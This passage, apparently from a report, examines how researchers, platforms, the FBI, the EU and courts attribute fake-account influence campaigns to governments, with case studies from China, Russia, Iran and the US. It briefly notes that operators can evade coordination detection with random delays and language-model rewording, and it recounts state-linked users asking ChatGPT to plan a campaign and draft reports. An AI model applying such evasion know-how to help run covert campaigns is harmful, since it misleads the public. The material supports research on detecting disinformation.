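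It is also unclear why one set of Iranian accounts would have stopped in January and another carried on in March. The IRGC may have arranged better connections after two embarrassing silences, or a different team may have run the new accounts. Most of the new accounts were less than a year old, according to Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*, and the Clemson list dates from September 2024, so they are not simply the old network renamed. Daily post counts for March, April and May would have helped to choose between these explanations, but X suspended most of the accounts after Clemson published its report.

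## Evidence that ties accounts to one operator and the operator to a government

To show that a government runs a set of accounts, an analyst has to show that one person or team operates them and that this operator works for the government. The accounts' behaviour can show that they share an operator, and anyone who can collect the posts can look for the signs. But a ministry, a public relations firm and a private citizen might all run a network of 60 accounts in the same way, so telling them apart usually takes records that the public can't see, such as registration details, contracts and bank transfers.

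### Finding accounts that act together

For the first step, researchers usually build a similarity network. They count how often each pair of accounts in a dataset did the same thing, such as reposting the same message within a minute of each other, publishing identical text, or sharing the same links in the same order. If the count is above a threshold, they draw a line between the two accounts. Groups of accounts with many lines among them may share an operator. The method works whether a program or a person does the posting, so it can find hand-run accounts that bot detectors miss. Keller and colleagues used it, with a one-minute limit, to study the South Korean agents.

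The threshold has to separate coordination from common enthusiasm, because two real fans of the same politician will sometimes repost at the same moment. If they post at random times, then

expected coincidences = 2 × time window × posts by A × posts by B ÷ time when both are online.

Suppose two people each repost an embassy's messages 1,000 times over 237 days, and both are online for the same 12 hours a day, or 170,640 minutes in all. By chance, they will repost within a minute of each other, in either order, about 12 times. If they do all their reposting in the same three hours every evening, this will happen about 47 times. If they each repost only 50 times over the 237 days, spread across the 12 hours, the expected number is 0.03. A threshold of two such coincidences would therefore flag many innocent pairs of busy accounts but almost no innocent pairs of quiet ones, so the threshold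 should depend on how much the accounts post and when.

Unrelated accounts can behave alike for innocent reasons other than chance. Two fans with alerts on for the same politician may both react within a minute of each new post. Pictures also spread between networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an X account, linked to the posts about American tariffs, that had shared images of the Philippine president already posted by accounts in a different Chinese operation. OpenAI did not consider this enough to link the two operations conclusively.

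The method can also miss real networks, because an operator can add random delays between accounts and have a language model reword each message. The most convincing patterns are ones that independent people would hardly ever produce. Researchers at Cardiff University found one in a China-linked operation, whose accounts repeatedly shared the same links in the same order.

### The Chinese ambassador's admirers in Britain

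In *China's Inauthentic UK Twitter Diplomacy*, Schliebs, Bailey and colleagues (2021) used several of these methods on users who engaged with the Twitter accounts of Liu Xiaoming, then China's ambassador in London, and his embassy. The University of Oxford researchers collected the two accounts' 3,070 tweets from June 2020 to January 2021, and 45,332 retweets and 52,733 replies by other users. They found 62 accounts that seemed to be working together. They compared these with the other 6,414 users who had engaged with one of China's diplomats in the UK and retweeted at least one Chinese diplomat anywhere.

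The 62 accounts made up 1% of the users but produced 44% of the retweets of the ambassador, and 75% in some weeks. Many posed as British people, with usernames such as @JenniferatUK.

The researchers found several signs of coordination:

- Eighteen accounts dated from just five days in 2020. Four of these opened within seven minutes of each other on 23 April.
- Sixteen accounts that had posted nothing in the first weeks of the study began amplifying the diplomats on 12 and 13 August. Nine of them were between one and four years old.
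- In several groups, somebody retweeted dozens of the ambassador's tweets within seconds from one account, then did the same from the next. This involved up to five accounts, in the same order, on many different days.
- More than half of the 62 accounts reacted to a diplomat's tweet with exactly the same words as another account. None of the comparison users did.
- In their replies, the 62 accounts used an average of 49 phrases of four to six words that the ambassador or embassy had also used. The comparison users averaged 0.5.

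The fixed order is the strongest sign, because independent fans would not take turns in the same sequence day after day. The creation dates are a little weaker as evidence than the summary suggests. It says nearly a third of the accounts opened within minutes of each other, but the study's table shows that some of the 18 opened hours apart on the same day.

Schliebs and colleagues also counted how often pairs of accounts retweeted or replied to the diplomats within 60 seconds of each other. Some pairs did so more than 80 times, while the comparison users showed no such pattern. But those users retweeted the two diplomatic accounts only about four times each on average, against 318 times for the 62 accounts, so they had little opportunity to coincide. Equally busy fans would be a fairer comparison. Some of the 62 accounts retweeted more than 1,000 times, and chance alone could produce 12 to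 47 coincidences between two accounts that busy. Eighty is still more than that, but the gap is smaller than the original comparison suggests. The researchers ruled out one innocent explanation, that the ambassador's new tweets were prompting both accounts, because many of the coincidences came hours or days after the original tweet.

The way they selected accounts also favours their conclusion. They put an account among the 62 only if it showed distinctive signs of coordination or very probably shared an operator with one that did. They would have moved any comparison user who showed such signs into that group, so the contrast between the groups partly results from the selection. The selection less easily explains why several different signs turned up in the same small set of accounts.

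By 1 March 2021 Twitter had suspended 31 of the accounts and their operators had deleted two. The researchers reported the remaining 29 on 28 April, and Twitter suspended them all by the next day. The suspensions support the finding that the accounts broke Twitter's rules on manipulation. But those rules apply to private individuals as well as governments, so the suspensions do not identify a sponsor.

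Schliebs and colleagues did not name a government, because their public data did not show who had registered the accounts or where they connected from. They could not tell whether the 62 accounts had one operator or several, since the signs of coordination were much stronger in some groups of accounts than in others. They also left open whether the ambassador and the accounts had taken their shared phrases from a third source. They had reason for caution. The previous year, the US State Department had accused Beijing of covertly boosting its diplomats on Twitter, and Twitter had replied that its first analysis of the department's data did not support the charge.

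Some details suggest that somebody with a particular interest in Liu was behind the accounts. Most very active accounts that amplify Chinese diplomats engage with dozens of them, but nearly all of these 62 amplified only those in the UK. Four accounts that had been dormant for years before August 2020 almost stopped again after Liu left the post in February 2021. These details would fit an embassy, a firm it had hired, or a junior official acting on his own to please his boss. They would also fit a private admirer, although few admirers run dozens of false identities. Associated Press' *Army of fake fans boosts China's messaging on Twitter*, from a joint investigation with the Oxford researchers, described much of Liu's popular support as manufactured. That description is justified, but it does not identify who ran the accounts.

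### The 968 accounts and the Russian security service

American investigators can demand the records that the Oxford researchers lacked. On 9 July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and obtained a warrant to search 968 accounts on X. It said RT, Russia's state-run news network, had developed the bot farm behind them.

The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, explains how the software, called Meliorator, worked. An operator chose a type of person, and the program filled in the name, location, politics and photograph. It then gave the persona a proxy, an intermediary computer whose IP address appears in place of the user's, in the country where the persona supposedly lived. A location label based on IP addresses,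 like the one X introduced in 2025, would therefore have matched the false profile.

Many of the personas claimed to be American. Even if all 968 had done so and joined the balloon debate, the American bot share would have risen by less than one percentage point.

The FBI did not start from the accounts' behaviour either. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* follows the investigation through the affidavit, the sworn statement with which an agent asks a judge for a warrant:

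1. An unnamed US government agency told the FBI about a bot farm and two RT employees who had set it up.
2. X gave the FBI the email addresses behind suspect accounts. Many belonged to unfamiliar domains.
3. The company that had sold the domains had a record of the buyer, who turned out to be a fictitious person with a VPN connection in Lithuania.
4. Somebody had created a Google account connected with the domains from a Russian IP address.
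5. That account listed a second email address for recovering a lost password, and the second address listed a third, which dated from December 2015.
6. The third address had a phone number attached, and the number led to one of the two RT employees.

The operators disguised the domains and the connections but forgot about an email address that was more than six years old when the project began. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* identifies the person traced through that address as Meliorator's lead developer.

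The case against the Russian state has several parts, which do not all have the same support:

| Alleged fact | Whom it points to | Where the FBI got it |
|---|---|---|
| A senior RT employee proposed the bot farm and RT's leadership approved it | State media staff | The other agency |
| The recovery addresses led to an RT employee's phone number | State media staff | Records from X, Google and the domain seller |
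| In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a "private intelligence organization" and recruited the two RT employees | The security service | The other agency |
| The Kremlin approved the organisation | The presidency | The other agency |

The Justice Department adds that the Kremlin financed the organisation, and that the FSB officer and other members had access to the bot farm. But the FBI itself could document the connection only as far as RT. The claims about the FSB and the Kremlin depend on secret evidence from an agency that the affidavit does not name. That agency may well have had excellent sources, since it knew whose phone number to expect, but outsiders can't check them. The announcement's headline also says that the FSB "operated" the bot farm, whereas its text says only that an FSB officer had access to it and that his organisation spread disinformation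 through it.

An affidavit presents one side, and a judge can grant a warrant without hearing from the accused. RT's deputy editor-in-chief, Anna Belkina, neither admitted nor denied anything in her reply to CyberScoop, joking that she was happy to tend her farm, a country house with tomatoes and strawberries. If the account trail is right, though, the bot farm was state-sponsored even without the FSB's involvement, because the RT employees built it for a state-run organisation with its leaders' approval.

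### A marketing firm in Manila

Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025) describes a case in which the accounts, the people who ran them and the audience were all in the Philippines, and the alleged client was a foreign embassy. Reuters reports that InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a Chinese-owned company in Manila, ran fake Facebook profiles that posed as pro-Beijing Filipinos. One, "Vince Dimaano", praised China's coast guard and its Sinovac vaccine and circulated negative articles about Western vaccines. A correct location label would have placed the account in the Philippines, where "Dimaano" claimed to be, so neither a map nor an internet shutdown in China could have exposed a foreign client.

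The case first came up at a Senate hearing in April 2025. Francis Tolentino, a senator running for re-election, showed a copy of a cheque from the Chinese embassy to InfinitUs. *Sen. Francis Tolentino accuses Chinese Embassy of financing troll farms* (Garcia, 2025) reports that he also showed an excerpt of an alleged August 2023 service agreement between an embassy official and the firm's marketing director. Tolentino cited 330 Facebook accounts and 30 X accounts, according to Asia News Network's *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded 'troll farm'*, but declined to hand out the contract.

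The cheque alone would prove little, because embassies hire marketing firms for open work, such as designing posters or managing a Facebook page. But Reuters also reviewed company documents, including the August 2023 contract, which gave InfinitUs the task of "guiding public opinion" on Facebook and X. Its reporters interviewed two former employees and two Philippine officials as well. The most useful documents were the firm's progress reports to the embassy, because they connect the client with the fake accounts. One listed comments that particular profiles had left on the embassy's pages, which let the reporters find the accounts. In others, the firm called the profiles an "army". In one from November 2024, it said that the army had spread a video on the drawbacks of the Typhon, an American missile system deployed in the Philippines.

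The accounts showed further signs of being fake. One profile used a stock photograph advertised as a "handsome Asian man", and "Vince" and two other accounts had posted nearly identical reviews of businesses. Reuters identified at least ten accounts and reported them to Meta, which confirmed that they broke its rules and removed them but did not comment on who was behind them. Ten confirmed accounts are far fewer than Tolentino's 360, but they are enough to show what kind of service the firm was providing.

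Another report described an "aggressive comment campaign" against Robert Ace Barbers, a congressman who supported a law on the country's maritime claims. His posts usually attracted several dozen comments, but in late November 2024 they attracted hundreds, many of them unproven accusations of crime. The target and month named in the report match this increase, but the report included no examples, so it doesn't show which comments came from InfinitUs. A firm that reports to a paying client also has a reason to exaggerate its work.

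A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry told Reuters that Beijing does not interfere in other countries' internal affairs and has no interest in interfering in Philippine elections. InfinitUs and its owner, Paul Li, did not answer Reuters' questions, but the company had earlier denied any "illicit digital activity". After the Senate hearing, Robles reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the embassy also strongly denied the accusations. None of these replies explains the progress reports. Unless the documents are forgeries, an arm of the Chinese government was paying for the accounts, which makes them state-sponsored in the sense used here.

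Later activity in the Philippines is less well documented. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism reported in April 2026 that fake accounts and influencers who support the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, had amplified the embassy's attacks on the center's newsroom (PCIJ (2026)). Like the Oxford finding, this shows which side the accounts were helping but not that anyone paid or ordered them to do it.

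Reuters reported in 2024 that the United States had also used fake accounts in the Philippines, as part of a programme during the pandemic to undermine Chinese vaccines. "Vince" was attacking Western vaccines and praising the Chinese one, so a researcher who found fake Filipinos on both sides of the vaccine argument would have been looking at accounts run by both China and the United States.

### A network that promoted American interests

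In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that had promoted Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia. The companies gave part of the data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which described it in *Unheard Voice* (2022). The network had more than 150 Twitter accounts, dozens of Facebook profiles, pages and groups, and accounts on Instagram and other platforms. It seems to have run a series of covert campaigns over almost five years.

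Descriptions of who was responsible changed as people with more data spoke. The Stanford Internet Observatory said that the operation probably originated in the United States. CyberScoop reported that it probably came from the United States and the United Kingdom, but that conclusive attribution was not yet available. Meta told The Record (2022), a cybersecurity news site, that the network originated within the US. These statements only gave a location, but later that year Meta wrote in a quarterly threat report that its investigation had found links to individuals associated with the US military.

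Meta's later statement, from 2022, gives more than a location, but "associated with" the US military could describe a serving officer under orders, a contractor or a former employee. Meta didn't say that the military ordered or paid for the accounts, and it didn't publish the registration or connection records behind the statement. A year later it used almost the same wording for Spamouflage, a huge and long-running Chinese spam operation, which it attributed to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Anyone who reads that as proof against the Chinese government should read the 2022 statement as proof against the US government. Both statements are strong evidence that people close to a state were involved, because Meta could see how those people connected, but neither shows who, if anyone, ordered the work.

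### What operators type into ChatGPT

AI companies have recently become another source of evidence, because operators ask chatbots to write their posts and their paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who had ChatGPT draft and polish work reports. Such records can show who was planning a campaign, what they intended and what they told their superiors.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user whom the company links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her. The plan consisted of negative comments about Takaichi, attacks on her stance on immigration, complaints about the cost of living, accusations of far-right leanings,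 anger about American tariffs, and praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused.

At the end of October the user returned and asked for help polishing a status report. It covered the first five elements but not Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had launched several hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts using it, starting in late October, on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Blogspot. The posts accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about tariffs, and many of the accounts were created around the same time. In November similar accounts switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. They also began to attack Takaichi over Taiwan, after she suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked the island.

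The hashtag is good evidence because hardly anyone writes "right-wing symbiont" in slightly odd Japanese. Finding criticism of a prime minister over tariffs would have confirmed nothing, since thousands of people make it. The user could still have seen the hashtag online and taken credit for somebody else's work, but that wouldn't explain how the user had outlined the campaign's main themes two weeks earlier.

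One X account also connects the campaign with older operations. In November 2025 it posted the anti-Takaichi hashtag five times. Its only earlier posts were nine replies in January attacking Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user's reports described harassing both and mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published dissidents' personal details. In 2024, OpenAI had already linked a site with that name in its logo to Spamouflage.

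The link to the Chinese state is harder for outsiders to check. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and the interrogation of a woman in China over a pro-Taiwan tweet, which suggests a police unit. But the description of the user as associated with law enforcement is based on OpenAI's own records, and the company concedes that it cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims.

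The user's figures also suggest that the operation was ineffective. One unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit view counts. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

OpenAI could see this only because the user used ChatGPT for the paperwork. The same reports mention experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models that operators can download and run on their own computers, where no AI company keeps a record of what they type.

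### Who can see the evidence, and how somebody could fake it

Everyone in these cases had a motive to persuade. Tolentino was campaigning, the US and Russia were adversaries, and OpenAI benefits from appearing vigilant. So it matters who can check each kind of evidence and how hard that evidence would be to fake.

| Evidence | Who can see it | How it could be fake or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Matching times, texts and creation dates | Anyone with access to the platform's public data | A rival copies a known network's slogans and schedule |
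| Registration emails and connection records | The platform, and police with a warrant | Proxies, invented names, or a planted recovery address |
| Payments | The bank, the payer and the payee, or whoever receives a leak | A forged cheque, or a real payment for some other service |
| Contracts and progress reports | The firm and its client, or whoever receives a leak | Forgery, or a firm that exaggerates its results |
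| Former employees | Reporters and courts | A grudge, a bribe or a faulty memory |
| Secret intelligence | The agency and the officials it briefs | A mistaken source, or a political motive |
| Text typed into an AI model | The AI company | A staged conversation by someone posing as an official |

A contract with an embassy could be forged, either by the operators themselves or by the embassy's enemies. According to the ChatGPT user, Chinese operators had forged documents from a US county court to get a dissident's account removed, and had posed as American immigration officials.

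How hard evidence is to forge usually depends on the order of events. A forger who wanted to frame the Chinese embassy in Manila could have looked up old public comments by "Vince" and written a progress report to match. The match between the report and the comments is therefore weak protection against forgery, and the former employees Reuters cites matter more. The Takaichi case would have been harder to stage. ChatGPT received the plan about two weeks before the posts appeared, so a forger would have had to submit the plan, run the campaign on several platforms, and count on OpenAI to notice. A hostile intelligence service could have done that with little effort, since the visible campaign was tiny, but it would also have needed to pass as a Chinese police employee in OpenAI's records.

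Evidence from two independent parties is even harder to fake. In the RT case, the other agency named the employee, and records from X, Google and the domain seller then led to the same person. In Manila, the bank that handled the embassy's cheque would be the equivalent source, because its ledger would show whether and when the payment took place.

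## Standards for attributing a campaign to a state

Researchers, platforms, the European Union, intelligence agencies and international courts differ in how much evidence they require before naming a government and in how they word the claim. Two statements that China "was behind" a campaign can therefore rest on very different amounts of proof.

### How researchers sort the evidence

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) divides evidence into three types. Technical evidence consists of digital and financial traces, such as a website's registration. Behavioural evidence is how accounts act, for example when they post and whom they repost. Contextual evidence covers what the accounts say, the political situation and who would benefit. Each type can come from open sources, proprietary sources such as a platform's connection records, or classified intelligence.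 Investigators also consider whether an accusation is lawful and proportionate, and what consequences it might have.

The grid sets no threshold that an attribution must meet. Its main use is to show what an attribution lacks, which is often a great deal. Pamment and Smith examined 59 reports on influence operations from 2017 to 2020. Of these, 36 started from an attribution that others, often a platform, had already made; 26 cited it and ten added their own evidence. Nineteen made an original attribution and four made none. Only ten of the 59 reports stated a confidence level, which was high in eight cases and medium in two.

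Evidence that fills a category in the method can still be weak. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Russian campaigns, and its technical examples vary greatly in strength. One is the website of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Internet Research Agency. The site used a major Russian registrar, hid its owner's name, shared an IP address with about 1,700 other sites and had free security certificates. Smith and colleagues accept that harmless sites have these features too, but argue that the combination raises confidence.

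The four features can't do much to raise the probability that a site is an influence site. If each feature were 1.1 times as likely on an influence site as on an ordinary one, the four together would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1⁴, or about 1.5. Even that is too high, because the features aren't independent. People who want a cheap, private Russian website tend to make all four choices. Nearly all the evidence comes from the foundation's known association with Prigozhin.

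After the EU banned the state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, looked for websites that replaced them. It counted a site only if at least two technical indicators matched, such as RT's own name servers or the Google Analytics account of a known RT site. An unrelated website would almost never share either of these.

Microsoft uses the same three types of evidence, as it explains in *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023). It cautions that several countries often want the same thing, and that one country can design a campaign to look like another's. Asking who benefits can therefore at best suggest who might be responsible.

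### What platforms mean by "linked to"

Platforms usually announce a conclusion without the data behind it, so readers have to rely on the wording. Smith and colleagues distinguish four grades, which fit several of the cases described earlier:

| Wording | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actors based in a country | Where the operators are | Meta's first statement on the pro-Western network of 2022 |
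| Individuals associated with an organisation | Whom the operators are connected to, but not who ordered the work | Meta's later statement about the US military |
| An organisation acting on behalf of a country | A tie to the government, such as a contract | The Manila marketing firm and the Chinese embassy |
| Particular people working for that organisation on the country's behalf | Who did the work and under whose authority | The FBI's account of the RT employees |

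Platforms can rarely determine by themselves who ran a network or whether a government directed it. DiResta, who spent years analysing their takedowns, writes that connection data might convince Twitter that a network operated from China without establishing either of these things.

A platform may also name a company without identifying its client. Pamment and Smith looked at Disinfodex, a database of 520 takedowns, about two-thirds of which were clearly attributed to somebody. Public relations and marketing firms made up 21% of the attributions, the largest category. Governments made up 7%, and intelligence agencies and militaries another 13%. The firms had probably worked for a government, a party or a business, but identifying the client requires payment records or private messages that the platform doesn't hold.

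Smith and colleagues adapt Jason Healey's scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks to classify a government's role in an influence operation. The scale has ten grades, from governments that forbid attacks and help to stop them to governments that carry them out. For the eight grades from "ignored" upwards, they list what an analyst would have to prove. A claim that a government encouraged a campaign can rest on officials repeating the campaign's messages, but a claim that it ordered one requires evidence of direct command.

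A report co-published by a Ukrainian government centre concludes with high confidence that Russia's part in one campaign about corruption in Ukraine was somewhere between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated". Outsiders run a state-shaped campaign with some informal help from the state, so the low end of that range falls just short of state sponsorship in the sense used here. The centre's involvement is a good reason to want the criteria spelled out, though not a reason to dismiss the judgement.

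### The EU's four labels

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, labels channels instead of campaigns. In its latest report on foreign information manipulation, EEAS (2026) counted 540 incidents during 2025 involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels. It classified the 3,000 or so that recurred most:

| Label | Share of channels | Relationship to the state |
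|---|---|---|
| Official state channels | 2.5% | Open |
| State-controlled outlets | 7% | Open |
| State-linked channels | 4.5% | Hidden, but the EEAS has established a link |
| State-aligned channels | 86% | Hidden, and the EEAS has not attributed them |

The last label sounds like an accusation but isn't one, because a channel can receive it by repeatedly appearing in the same incidents as known state channels. The boundary also shifts within the report, which elsewhere gives the state-aligned share as 91%.

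One network in the report shows that bots' alignment with a country can be weak evidence of who sponsors them. The same bots on X amplified both Spamouflage, the Chinese spam operation, and Operation Overload, which circulates fake news videos that suit Russia. The EEAS found no other sign that the two operations shared accounts, and suggests that different customers had hired the same network. An analyst who knew of only one customer would have linked the bots to the wrong country half the time.

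The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, though it says they show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese channels. The EEAS says on its web page *The threat landscape* that it focuses "in particular on Russia and China", so its figures don't show how much other governments do. The figures also overrepresent X, which accounted for 88% of the recorded instances partly because its data was easier to get.

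### Probability words and confidence levels

Intelligence agencies try to state how sure they are. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent described this in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay the CIA has published.

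US intelligence agencies must now use fixed terms for probability, set out in *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Britain's scale defines "unlikely" as 25–35%, so a 40% chance counts as unlikely only on the US scale. ODNI also requires analysts to explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, what would change their minds.

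Confidence, unlike probability, describes how good the information behind an estimate is, so an analyst can be highly confident that the odds are even. ODNI's directive forbids putting a probability word and a confidence level in the same sentence but does not define the levels. A study by the National Intelligence University (2024) describes applying that guidance as a struggle and raises the question of whether agencies should use confidence levels at all.

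Microsoft borrows its definitions of confidence levels from a 2007 US intelligence estimate of Iran's nuclear intentions. High confidence requires high-quality information or a question that allows a solid judgement, and the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible but too thin or too poorly corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary.

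Smith and colleagues compare confidence scales and equate Microsoft's "high confidence" with 60–79%, although Microsoft's own paper gives no percentages. On that reading, a claim made with high confidence could have up to a 40% chance of being false.

### When a campaign is legally a state's act

International law has its own rules for when a state is responsible for someone's conduct. *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025), an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, separates this legal question from technical attribution, the gathering of evidence about who carried out an act. The usual starting point for the legal question is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of state bodies such as ministries, police forces and embassies counts as the state's own. Under Article 7, this holds even if officials exceed their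 orders, provided they act in an official capacity.

Under Article 8, the conduct of private people and companies counts as the state's if they are in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped plan their operations. The court still did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they happened. In 2007 the court applied the same test to the Srebrenica massacre and rejected the looser test of "overall control" that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used.

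A government can therefore pay for a troll farm without every post being legally attributed to it. The state is still responsible for the payment itself, as the United States was for arming the contras. The Manila case fits the instructions test better than the control test, because the embassy contracted the firm to guide public opinion on Facebook and X. A court would still ask whether the embassy had requested fake profiles or only publicity.

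The law can also attribute more to a state than ordinary usage does. If a police officer ran fake accounts without his superiors' approval, most people would hesitate to call it government policy. But if he did it in his official capacity, Article 7 would make it the state's conduct.

Even if a campaign is attributed to a state, a legal case also requires that the conduct break an international obligation. The EEAS describes foreign information manipulation as mostly not illegal. The rule most likely to apply is the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, but it requires coercion, which would be hard to show in an online argument about a balloon.

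### One bot share under each standard

In the balloon data, 64% of the accounts that claimed to be in China counted as bots. In the table, that figure is the analyst's only evidence.

| Standard | How far the 64% gets |
|---|---|
| Pamment and Smith's grid | It partly fills one box, open-source behavioural evidence. Nothing technical connects the accounts to an operator. |
| Platform wording | It falls short of the lowest grade, "actors based in China", because profiles give only a claimed location. |
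| EEAS labels | It earns none. Even "state-aligned" needs a connection with known state channels. |
| US intelligence language | It supports an estimate, but a low one with low confidence. |
| Article 8 | It identifies no person, instruction or breach of an obligation, so there is nothing to attribute. |

Only the intelligence scale lets the analyst say anything about the government, because it includes terms for weak evidence. In the illustrative figures at the start, a high bot share raised the chance that a government was running bots from 20% to 25%, which is "unlikely" on ODNI's scale. An analyst following the directive would add that nobody had measured the detector's errors or where the accounts were operated from, and that either measurement could change the estimate.

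### Comparing rival explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses for choosing among rival explanations. The analyst lists every plausible explanation before weighing any of them, then judges how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that is about equally likely under all of them, however suspicious it looks, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The last step is to check which single items of evidence would overturn the result if they proved false.

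The table below uses invented probabilities instead of the "consistent" and "inconsistent" marks in Heuer's version, because probabilities show more clearly how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between explanations. The calculation starts from a 20% chance of government involvement, split equally between the state's own team and a contractor, with the other 80% divided equally among the remaining explanations. The last column gives the chance of government involvement given the evidence in that row and all the rows above it.

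| Evidence | State team | State's contractor | Commercial operator | Diaspora or volunteers | Detector error | Chance of government involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bot share among accounts claiming the country | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| Posts support the government's position | 90% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 50% | 38% |
| Several accounts repost in the same fixed order for weeks | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1% | 1% | 76% |
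| Leaked progress reports to a ministry list the accounts | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | over 99% |

The bot share is as likely under detector error as under a state campaign, so it can't separate the two. The fixed order almost rules out real enthusiasts and detector error, which is why the total doubles. But it hardly distinguishes a contractor from a commercial operator (40% against 30%). An analyst who stopped there would still give the commercial explanation a 22% chance, and only the progress reports settle which of the two it was.

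The last row is also where an error would change the final result most. If somebody might have forged the reports to frame the government, the reports are more likely under the innocent explanations. Raising their probability under those three explanations from 0.1% to 2% lowers the final result from over 99% to 92%.

The table also omits the possibility that a rival government is posing as this one. When an analyst leaves out a hypothesis, its share of the probability goes to the others. *Case study*, a chapter for journalists on an operation called Endless Mayfly, gives the risk of such false flags as one reason to combine several indicators and state a level of confidence.

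### Which governments get named

Analysts often judge how plausible it is that a government is behind a campaign by looking at which governments have run similar campaigns before. The public record of past campaigns comes largely from platforms and has serious gaps.

Pavliuc (2021), in *State-backed Information Manipulation*, searched all 211 million tweets then in Twitter's archive of removed accounts. The tweets came from 19 countries or groups, and Pavliuc had to rely on what the paper calls Twitter's "proprietary attribution methodology". Journalists documented errors in the archive in 2018 and 2019. Twitter corrected some of them, and in one case moved accounts from its Russian data to its Venezuelan data.

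The country names in Pavliuc's table don't all mean the same thing. Some name the government that Twitter held responsible, but "Ghana + Nigeria" names where a network operated. Twitter had associated that network with Russia.

Outsiders can seldom check platforms' attribution decisions. Pamment and Smith cite a report by Graphika, which could not independently verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence. They also argue that researchers whom platforms brief in advance come to depend on those platforms and are unlikely to contradict them.

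Political pressure can discourage companies and governments from naming the state behind a campaign. In 2023, Joseph Menn and other journalists reported that Meta and Twitter had both responded to pressure from India not to attribute campaigns. India does not appear in Pavliuc's table, and neither does the United States, although Twitter and Meta removed a pro-American network the following year. Pamment and Smith cite reports that the EU softened a 2020 paper on pandemic disinformation after diplomatic pressure from Beijing.

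Selective attribution can make equally active governments look very different. Suppose two governments each run ten campaigns and a platform catches five from each. If the platform names the sponsor in all five of the first government's campaigns but in only one of the second's, the record will list five campaigns for one government and one for the other. An analyst who uses that record to set starting odds will be more likely to blame the first government for the next campaign, and any new accusation will then add to the record. Pamment and Smith suspect something similar explains why more than 40% of the reports they studied named actors in Russia, since analysts know Russian methods well and naming Russia carries little political risk.

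### Who can still check a claim

Fewer outsiders can test an attribution now than five years ago. Twitter last added to its public archive in December 2021. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it gave a group of researchers data on six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three connected to China and three to Iran.

According to DiResta, the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, and the DFRLab used that data to examine the networks' behaviour, the limits of Twitter's attribution and the size of the audience. The six networks had posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. Nobody has been able to do the same for the 200,000 accounts that X announced in August 2026, because X has not released the data.

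The Observatory published more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024, then closed under political pressure. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, lost its funding. By early 2024 X had largely stopped exchanging information with other platforms, and the Observatory found dozens of accounts still active there that Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China. In 2026 a State Department contractor advertised for researchers to investigate foreign influence campaigns, so some of this work may resume.

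EU law, by contrast, has expanded researchers' access to platform data, at least on paper. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

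The law could help with some of the problems described here, since a vetted researcher might ask for the internal data behind a bot count or for a sample of removed accounts. But the research must concern risks to the EU, so a dispute between Washington and Beijing may not qualify. Platforms can also object that disclosure would endanger their security or trade secrets, and they could easily make that objection to sharing data on how they catch fake accounts. Even full access would not reveal who paid an operator.

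### Accusing too early or waiting too long

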